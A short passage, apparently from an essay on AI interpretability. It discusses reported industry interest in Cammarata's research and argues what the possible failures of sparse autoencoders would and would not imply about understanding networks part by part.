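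The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had discussed buying or working with Goodfire, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's research. Such interest is no better a guide to whether the research will last than the early praise for CCS was.

If Cammarata is right, SAEs should have been discounted more, because they would lose much of their original purpose if networks mostly lack the entangled features they were built to separate. But anyone who concluded from their failures that people can't understand a network part by part would have gone too far, because those failures would reflect a problem with the method.
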